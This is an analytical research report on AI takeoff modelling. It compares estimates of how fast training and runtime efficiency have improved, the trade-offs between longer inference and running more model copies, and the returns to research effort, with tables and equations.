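Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar rate for language models. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to reach a given score, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute 10-fold requires 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude), though these two token counts differ only 14-fold. The difference in inference compute is probably even smaller than 14-fold, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token.

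This comparison mixes models with different designs and release dates, so the rate is rough. Two other patterns matter more for modelling AI takeoff. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and scores levelled off beyond some budget for models from every release period.

Where the gains from longer thinking level off depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual, from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit answers repeatedly. On command-line tasks, advanced mathematics and expert-level questions, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets. *More compute, more capability*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute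 (AISI), reports that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. On a test of medical advice, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from ten models, all older than today's best, on tasks that mixed search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Longer runs helped at first, but then scores levelled off or fell, partly because agents lost correct answers they had found. When the models made several attempts in parallel, they often produced a correct answer but failed to select it.

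The way agents share the work also matters. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on a small open model 12 hours on each of 12 automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up chip code and writing formal proofs. Taking the best of 50 independent agents gave at least 81% of the gain from taking the best of 100. On the one task where they tested the effect of working longer, the average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12.

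Agents did much better when they worked in teams of ten and shared notes. Averaged over the tasks, the best of ten teams scored 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents. At equal cost, teams also beat five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the eight tasks compared. Runtime compute could therefore make up for weaker training on half of these tasks, all of which had a reliable automatic score.

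### When a tenth of the copies is enough

If the developer with 1,000 copies lets each one use ten times as many tokens for a day's research, each copy takes up 100 chips instead of 10, so the cluster can run only 100 copies. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord makes the same point about deployment, arguing that if a model needs 100 times more inference compute, its developer can run only 1% as many copies when training ends.

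If longer thinking cuts the number of copies from 1,000 to 100, each remaining copy has to do the work of ten original ones to keep research effort the same. But even if the copies didn't improve at all, progress wouldn't necessarily slow tenfold. In Davidson and Houlden's main model, losing nine-tenths of the copies only halves the pace, because large workforces duplicate work and share a fixed supply of experiments. Longer thinking would then make up for the lost copies if it doubled the pace of a workforce of a given size.

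Ten times more thinking seems to fall somewhat short of doubling the pace of research. Ord's rule of thumb, based on the studies by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, is that ten times more inference is worth about as much as five times more training. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, five times more training makes an AI's choice of experiments about 1.5 times as valuable, or about 1.8 times with Kokotajlo's 2026 values. Ord's rule may be too generous for research judgement, which is harder to check than a Hex move or a program.

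Longer thinking doesn't have to improve each attempt as much to be worthwhile when many agents work on the same problem and only the best result counts. Suppose the developer has enough compute for 200 ordinary attempts to speed up a program, or 20 attempts that each use ten times the compute. Wang and colleagues calculate that, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, the 20 longer attempts should produce a better top result once their average score is 0.88 standard deviations higher. In their tests, a team of ten agents beat a single agent by 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations on average, depending on the task.

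Measured exchange rates between training and inference can't show in general whether longer thinking or extra copies would produce better research. Cunningham and colleagues used one such rate to estimate how many copies a better model is worth. Their calculation assumes that a model that thinks ten times longer is worth ten copies, so it can't be used to compare the two. A direct test would give the same research problems and the same total compute to many agents that think briefly and to a few that think longer.

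### Using spare copies to widen what AI can do

Longer thinking could be worth much more under Tadepalli's rule, because it can let AI do a wider range of tasks. In the earlier example with 1,000 employees and 10 million AI researchers, AI could do only half of all research tasks, which limited research effort to the equivalent of about 4,000 people.

AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens frontier models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the developer gives each AI researcher 20 times more compute, it then has 500,000 AI researchers. If the horizon on research tasks also grows sevenfold, the share of work that needs people falls from 50% to about 4% under Tadepalli's fitted distribution of task lengths, and research effort rises to the equivalent of about 300,000 people. Under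 his less favourable fit, people still do 18% of the work, and research effort is equivalent to about 29,000 people.

These figures rely on cybersecurity tasks with clear goals, so they are only illustrative. The calculation may also overstate how many copies the developer has to give up. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task needs more tokens because it involves more work. A 14-hour task contains seven times as much work as a 2-hour task. If a sevenfold increase in tokens accounts for the additional work, only the remaining factor of about three is extra compute per hour of work.

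Either way, this benefit ends once extra thinking stops helping. After that, the developer needs a better-trained model to widen the range of tasks further. Longer thinking could therefore produce a large jump in research effort without changing the long-run explosion condition.

### How cheaper running makes training cheaper

Training also uses runtime compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer has to run the model to generate those attempts, so a technique that makes the model cheaper to run also lowers the cost of this part of training.

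The saving depends on s, the share of training compute that goes to running the model. If runtime efficiency rises by a factor of N, the same training run costs this fraction of what it did before:

1 − s + s/N

According to Ord, a chart from the July 2025 launch of xAI's Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as the initial training on text. Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of the training compute and four-fifths of that goes to running the model, so s is 0.4. In the hypothetical cluster, doubling runtime efficiency would then cut a training run from one million chip-days to 800,000. Even if running the model took no compute at all, the training run would still take 600,000 chip-days.

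In the sum rule, every 1% gain in runtime efficiency now also acts as a gain of s% in training efficiency. The condition becomes:

(1 + γ × s) × r_N + γ × r_T > 1

With both returns at 0.7 and γ at 0.5, the sum rises from 1.05 to 1.19. This moderate boost shrinks as runtime efficiency improves and s falls, unless the developer expands its reinforcement learning. An estimate of r_T based on actual training costs may already include this saving, and a modeller would then count it twice.

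Savings on reinforcement learning may also be worth less than savings on other training. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few data points and that better algorithms have probably improved the returns since. It agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. In one comparison in Ord's paper, a reasoning model used chains of thought about 30 times longer than those of the ordinary model it probably came from. This kind of training gain improves the model but means the developer can run fewer copies, and it contributes to the rising price of running frontier models.

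Training can also make the benefits of long thinking permanent. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, played against itself with thousands of search steps per move. DeepMind then trained the program's network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so the network became stronger even without searching. The next round of search started from this better network. Ord suggests that developers could improve language models in a similar way, by having a model think for a long time about hard problems and then training a new model on the best results. Every later copy would benefit without having to repeat the long thinking.

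Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for this loop are in place, because running costs have fallen sharply and developers are training smaller models on more data. Public data don't show whether any company has made it work. It should work best in mathematics and programming, where a developer can check the results before training on them.

### Two channels or one with an exchange rate

If developers could always exchange runtime compute for training compute at the same rate, a single measure of software progress would be enough. Ord's rule has this form:

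effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A modeller could convert any runtime saving into training compute and use one variable, but Ord warns that relying too much on such formulas can hide important changes, because the benefit of inference varies between tasks and inference uses compute every time the model runs. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly concludes that a comparison between model size and inference compute is "not a conversion factor".

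Ignoring the extra compute that longer thinking requires can produce a large error. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse count the threefold yearly gain that Anthropic estimates from improvements after training as extra training efficiency, though they note that many of these improvements make better use of extra inference compute. By Ord's rule, getting the same gain from longer thinking alone would take nearly five times as much inference compute. In that case, a modeller who credited every copy with the gain but left the number of copies unchanged would overstate the workforce almost fivefold.

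Some evidence also suggests that the channels are not cleanly separate. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 106 language models to find the best way to train a model when the developer plans to sample many answers. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. They found it best to train a much smaller model on far more data than the Chinchilla law recommends. The amount of training needed for a given capability therefore depends on how much thinking the developer allows at runtime. However, the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

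A modeller can fix the number of tokens per task. Training efficiency then measures the compute needed to train a model that reaches a given score within that token budget, and runtime efficiency measures the compute needed to produce the tokens. An exchange rate describes the effect of changing the budget.

But the exchange rate needs a limit. In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR points out that the minimum spending needed for a model to reach a target score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. If it can't, lower running costs only allow more copies that fail at the same task. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE already include such a limit, and this seems to fit the evidence better than either a single variable or two unconnected channels.

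The limit probably rises as models improve. Ruiloba Portilla found that the token budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. Training progress may therefore make each runtime saving more valuable. GATE, which caps longer thinking at a fixed multiple of running compute, omits this effect.

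## How fast training costs and running costs have fallen

A takeoff model that separates training efficiency from runtime efficiency needs a growth rate for each. Researchers estimate training efficiency by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach the same performance. They estimate runtime efficiency mostly from prices, which depend on much more than computation. The rates below are annual factors, so a factor of 3 means that the same result takes a third as much computation or money a year later.

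### Image recognition

The simplest measurements come from programs that label photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the arithmetic operations needed to train networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in the field. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, the most efficient design could be trained to match that score with 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the number needed had halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year.

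Eth and Davidson cite a similar OpenAI figure for running costs, which halve about every 15 months, or fall by a factor of 1.8 a year. However, the network that took the least computation to train didn't take the least to run. EfficientNet-b0, which set the 44-fold record for training, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, but its computation per pass was only halved. The computation needed to run a finished network is roughly proportional to the computation per pass, so EfficientNet-b0 probably took about half as much to run as AlexNet. ShuffleNet, a slightly older design, cut the computation per pass 5.5-fold relative to AlexNet, but total training computation only 25-fold.

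The 44-fold figure also depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and counting only those 62 would reduce the gain to 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, the measured efficiency of later designs often rose by a factor of two to four. A one-month difference between the halving times for training and running is therefore too small to be meaningful. Epoch AI's later estimate, which Tadepalli also uses, is that the compute needed to train image recognition models halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

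### Training language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score for how well it predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = L₀ + P / M^a + Q / D^b

L is the prediction error, M is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the error that no model can remove, and P, Q, a and b are constants. To account for better methods, the paper replaces M and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the model's publication date. A model from 2020 then behaves like a larger model from 2015 that was trained on more data.

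The fit gives one doubling time for how efficiently models use parameters and another for how efficiently they use data. Training compute is proportional to M × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1 / T_compute = 1 / T_parameters + 1 / T_data

The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

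The main weakness is that better methods and larger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In a newsletter review of the estimates, Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that relaxing this assumption could reduce the growth rate to as little as one-ninth of the estimate. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The scores also leave out any gains made after the main training run.

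*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of ability instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models do too well on them, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. For this they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, so differences within a generation come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of compute on a natural logarithmic scale. Among the best models of their time, capability also rose by 0.297 a year more than compute could explain. The annual factor is therefore:

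e^(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6

A factor of 6 per year is equivalent to doubling every 4.6 months, and Chan and colleagues based the 4.5-month doubling time in their timetable on this figure.

This estimate depends heavily on twelve LLaMA models. The first two generations give factors of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the third generation's result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

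The factor of 6 may also include gains from using more runtime compute. Every model that raised the capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The calculation includes only training compute, so when longer thinking improves a score, the improvement looks like better training. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute.

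Other estimates for language models have central values between about 3 and 20. The Epoch AI article gives a best guess of 10 for all training, including the stages after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author says this guess could change for arbitrary reasons.

A single comparison in the same article gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Together with the scores of other GPT models, this implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

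Developers' own figures don't settle the matter. Anthropic gives no reasoning for its informal estimate of the gains made after training.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

All these estimates treat better software as the same multiplier for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular improvements.

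Most of the improvements tested on transformers each saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so they saved less together than their separate results implied. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the older LSTM architecture with the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times less. Extending these curves to the much larger training runs of 2023 gives a total gain since 2012 of:

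352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = about 3,400

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else the researchers included for 2.6-fold. The exact combined gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains in larger training runs.

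Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. As training runs grow at that rate, the efficiency advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year, even if nobody changes the transformer. Compared with an older transformer, the same sequence of models shows no gain in efficiency.

In the hypothetical cluster, training runs stay at one million chip-days, so this source of measured progress would stop. But progress wouldn't necessarily fall to the rate of the small improvements. One of Tadepalli's estimates of the progress that doesn't depend on scale is the 2.6-fold remainder, or about 9% a year, which leaves out the invention of the transformer. A developer that already had a 2023-sized cluster but still used LSTMs would have gained a factor of several hundred by switching to transformers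 on the same chips. On fixed hardware, progress of this kind would come in rare, large jumps, and a smooth historical average is little help in predicting how often they would happen.

The gain also depends on the size of the training run. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain may be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. They also point out that a method that works well at large scale may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer without compute to spare could miss it.

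This evidence comes from experiments that used less than about 10^18 FLOP. Applying the results to 2023 training runs requires extrapolating over four or five orders of magnitude, and few people have tried to find the best way to train large LSTMs. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the efficiency gain from the transformer was only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, while the experiments suggest a gain of about 77-fold for runs of the size common in 2017. But the transformer's advantage did grow with scale within the range the experiments covered, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

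### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI's best guess is that training methods become ten times more efficient each year, which would make them about a million times more efficient over that period. The two architectures don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. The article suggests that much of it came from better data, since developers now filter their training text carefully and use AI models to write some of it.

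Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model called its teacher, can appear to save a very large share of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. But efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

In a takeoff model, distillation therefore shouldn't count as an ordinary gain in training efficiency. It lets a developer reproduce an existing capability cheaply, but it doesn't let the developer spend its full training budget and get a model 30 times better trained than the teacher. The main benefit is a model that is cheaper to run. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes models known to be distilled, which makes its factor of 6 more relevant to the frontier.

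### Falling prices for the same performance

The largest estimated falls in running costs come from price data. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. Chan and colleagues cite this result in suggesting that runtime efficiency may be growing even faster than training efficiency.

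*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a much slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering.

They attribute part of the difference to what each study priced. Cottier and colleagues compared prices per token, while the newer study multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on the whole benchmark. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the new model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of running the benchmark only halves. This matters most for reasoning models. The newer study also leaves out the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it has almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

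Both studies found that prices fell fastest at high levels of performance. On the science benchmark, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may use distillation and other cost-saving techniques more on their stronger models. The first model to reach a new score is also rarely built to be cheap, which leaves plenty of room for savings.

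List prices not adjusted for performance have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with no clear trend for the most expensive. These figures understate progress because a new model is usually better than an older one at the same price. The curves also fit the data poorly.

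### From prices to computation

The price of having a model complete a benchmark is the product of four things:

price = tokens × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

Runtime efficiency covers only the number of tokens and the computation per token. Better chips reduce the cost of computation, and competition reduces the markup, but neither would let a cluster with fixed hardware run more copies of a model.

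Markups can change suddenly. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as evidence that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power more than cost. Du also uses a statistical test to date the start of intense price competition to May 2024, one month after the data in *The Price of Progress* begin, so competition probably affected prices for almost all of the period that study covers.

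Measuring training in dollars has the same problem. In a public contest to train an image-recognition network cheaply, the cost fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell only 10-fold. They attribute the rest to better chips, cheaper cloud computing and more efficient use of the hardware.

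To isolate the algorithmic part of the price decline, *The Price of Progress* begins with the cheapest available price for each model. It keeps only models that no earlier model beats on both score and price, then fits this equation:

log(price) = constant + b₁ × score + b₂ × time

The score is on a scale that stretches the top and bottom, because going from 98% to 99% is harder than going from 50% to 51%. The coefficient b₂ gives the change in price over time at a fixed score.

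Next, the researchers repeat the calculation using only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the computation costs. Finally, they remove the effect of cheaper hardware. The annual factors change as follows:

| Models and adjustment | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models at the best prices | 5.3 | 11.7 |
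| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The first adjustment barely changes the decline for science but removes more than half of it for mathematics. The remaining factor of about 3 has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. There weren't enough open-weight results to do this for software engineering.

The hardware adjustment assumes that the cost of computation falls by 30% a year, so it multiplies each factor by 0.7. But the title of the source for that number says that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 instead, giving 3.5 and 3.6. The difference is small compared with the width of the intervals.

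The choice of models matters more. If the researchers include every open-weight model on the science benchmark, not just those that were the best value at each date, the factor after the hardware adjustment is 0.85, so there is no measurable improvement. They reply that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. This is reasonable, and a developer automating its own research would presumably use the best techniques available. But the factor of 3 then describes progress among the best-value models, not typical progress.

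Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a lower, independent estimate from Saad-Falcon and colleagues. That study of energy use found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, or about 1.8-fold a year.

Some of the gains in running costs may also depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, runs only part of its network at a time. Among open-weight models, this design gives the best value at medium and high levels of performance, but ordinary models are cheaper at the lowest levels. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each part of the network must exceed a certain size to be useful.

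### Why the best models cost more to use

While the price of a given level of performance fell, the price of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Better scores came from larger models and longer reasoning, which increased costs faster than efficiency reduced them. If prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much. OpenAI's o3, an extreme example, cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on a set of visual puzzles.

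On the science benchmark, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. On mathematics and software engineering, scores improved almost as quickly when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant. They think reinforcement learning may have helped more on those tasks. The trend in frontier prices is based on only seven record-holding models for science and five for each of the other two benchmarks.

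For the hypothetical developer with 1,000 copies, a runtime factor of 3.2 means that a year later the same chips could run 3,200 copies as good as the originals. If the developer always switched to the best model instead, and the chips needed per copy rose as fast as frontier prices, it would have between 56 and 333 copies. The actual number would probably be higher, because a developer with fixed hardware couldn't keep training larger models as the industry has done. But it could still run its models for longer on each problem, which would use up part of the runtime gain.

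### Comparing the two rates

The table collects the annual factors. Intervals are 95% unless it says otherwise.

| Measurement | Source | Period | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, image recognition | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | |
| Training, image recognition | Epoch AI's statistical estimate | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Training, text prediction | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
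| Training, extrapolated experiments | Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | |
| Training, many benchmarks | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Training, all stages, best guess | Epoch AI | recent years | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Running, image recognition | OpenAI, as cited by Eth and Davidson | 2012–2017 | 1.8 | |
| Running, price per token at fixed performance | Cottier and colleagues | up to early 2025 | 9 to 900 | |
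| Running, price per benchmark at fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | 2024–2025 | about 5 to 12 | 0.7 to 32 (90%) |
| Running, algorithmic part of that price | Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | 2024–2025 | about 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%) |
| Running, energy with hardware held constant | Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 1.8 | |

Running costs seem to fall much faster than training costs if we compare raw prices with training compute, as in Eth and Davidson's starting figures. Most of the gap disappears once we remove the effects of hardware and markups. Running efficiency then improves by a factor of 3.2 a year, which means it doubles about every 7 months, compared with 8.4 months for training efficiency.

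Tadepalli concludes that the training and running estimates agree, and he pools them to estimate efficiency progress, but the data are too imprecise to show whether the two differ. The central estimate of the running factor is 1.2 times that of the training factor. If we treat the two estimates as independent, with roughly symmetrical errors on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.4 to 3.5. Running costs could therefore be falling much faster than training costs, or much more slowly.

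The two estimates also cover different periods. The data on training efficiency end in 2023, just before the price data begin. If we use the factor of 6 from the 2025 benchmark study, which covers more recent models, training efficiency has grown faster than runtime efficiency. None of the measurements includes models from 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that runtime efficiency may be growing faster. They could still be right, but the price data they cite don't establish it.

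Neither the training measurements nor the running-cost measurements hold the other kind of compute constant. The benchmark study doesn't limit how long models think, so it may count extra runtime compute as better training. The price study may likewise count extra training compute as a fall in running costs, because it doesn't limit how long developers train a small model. Villalobos and Atkinson, for example, measured a 5-fold saving in running costs that came from training a smaller model on more data.

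That second effect could be large. At 3.2-fold a year, the algorithmic part of the price decline compounds to about 6.4-fold over the 19 months of the study. If developers had made the whole shift to smaller, longer-trained models in that time, the shift alone would explain a 5-fold decline. They probably made much of it earlier, so its contribution should be smaller. But a modeller who used a factor of 6 for training and 3.2 for running would still count some running savings that the developer had gained by spending more on training.

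## How much research effort each kind of gain takes

If running costs fall to a third each year, progress could either accelerate or fade after full automation, depending on how much research it took to cut those costs. Modellers calculate r by dividing the growth rate of an efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, so the annual factors for training and running give only the numerator.

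Suppose that runtime efficiency triples each year at a developer whose research staff doubles each year. Taking natural logarithms turns both factors into growth rates:

r = ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.10 / 0.69 = about 1.6

At those returns, each doubling of automated research effort would eventually more than double the number of copies, so progress would accelerate. If the staff had quadrupled each year instead, with costs falling just as fast, r would be about 0.8 and progress would slow down after automation.

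Real fields differ in this way too. Programs for linear programming became about nine times as efficient in 20 years, doubling in efficiency about every six years. Training efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, about eight times as fast. Yet *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r not much higher for image recognition, at 1.44 compared with 1.08 for linear programming. The paper's figures imply that the number of people publishing grew by about 8% a year in linear programming and about 90% a year in image recognition.

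### Estimates by field

The table compares these 2024 estimates with the ones Ho and Whitfill published in 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Field | Efficiency measured | r, 2024 | r, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | |
| Linear programming | Running | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | |
| Logic puzzles | Running | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | |
| Image recognition | Training | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
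| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed in training | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | about 1.2 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | Training | | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |

Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. They fitted the law of motion to 255 data points from 2013 to 2024 and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be above 1.

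Over the same period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This simple ratio is reliable only when both quantities grow steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. If the fitted model is right, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, so Stockfish could not have kept improving at 55% a year.

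Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years for the other fields, so they couldn't fit the equation in the same way. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r, roughly 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that single rate and the growth in the number of authors. The result for image recognition, 1.44, is almost identical to the simple ratio of 1.45. That ratio can be badly misleading, as the chess data show, and a single data point isn't enough to check whether it is misleading here.

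The very high figure for logic puzzles has an even weaker basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's summary, which says only that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Ho and Whitfill used the same method for the 2025 estimates, with publication records as the measure of effort. Language models are the only AI field in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. But Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort for language models, using OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. By this measure, effort grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year. They put growth in training efficiency at 1.1, so:

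r = 1.1 / 1.15 = about 0.96

Switching from publications to a company's own inputs therefore halves the estimate and moves it across the threshold.

Takeoff models already use some of these figures. Epoch AI's *GATE* takes a value of about 1.25 from the 2024 estimates and applies it to its single software variable. That value is an average that includes a chess estimate of runtime efficiency and an image-recognition estimate of training efficiency, so it doesn't describe either kind of efficiency.

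### No direct estimate for running AI

Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, though there is one slight exception. Epoch AI notes that the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs to learn a task, but that isn't a runtime measure either. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 comes closest to a runtime measure, but it includes training estimates and divides by the growth of all research staff at AI companies, not just those who work on running costs.

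The estimate of r for runtime efficiency could change a lot depending on how fast the number of people working on it grew. The previous section's best estimate was that runtime efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year. If the number of people working on it grew 2.4-fold a year, like the staff in Tadepalli's estimate, r would be about 1.3. If companies facing large bills for serving customers expanded those teams fourfold a year, r would be about 0.8. If the teams grew only 50% a year, r would be about 2.9.

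No public data show which of these is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and to separate researchers from engineers, but those numbers wouldn't show who works on training models and who works on running them. Some work contributes to both, since a researcher who makes a smaller model equally good reduces the cost of training and of running it.

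### Whether runtime returns should be higher or lower

Runtime improvements are often quick and cheap to test. An engineer who has written faster code for a finished model can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their costs. Testing a new training method may take many training runs, some of them large.

Quick tests raise r only if they help additional researchers contribute more, which increases λ, or if they slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find, which lowers β. If every test takes a tenth of the time, progress may be ten times faster, but r stays the same if only the constant in the law of motion changes and not the exponents. An increase in λ seems plausible on fixed hardware, because researchers with small experiments spend less time waiting for chips. Still, chess developers can test changes automatically by having programs play each other, and the best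 estimate of r for chess is below 1.

Runtime efficiency may also be closer to its limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed, however many engineers work on it.

They also describe a process with two necessary parts, each using 50 units of compute, where AI can improve only one part. Cutting that part's compute use by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Even if it needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Returns fall towards zero unless researchers also improve the other part. Both examples could also apply to training, and some algorithms have improved by factors of thousands without reaching a limit.

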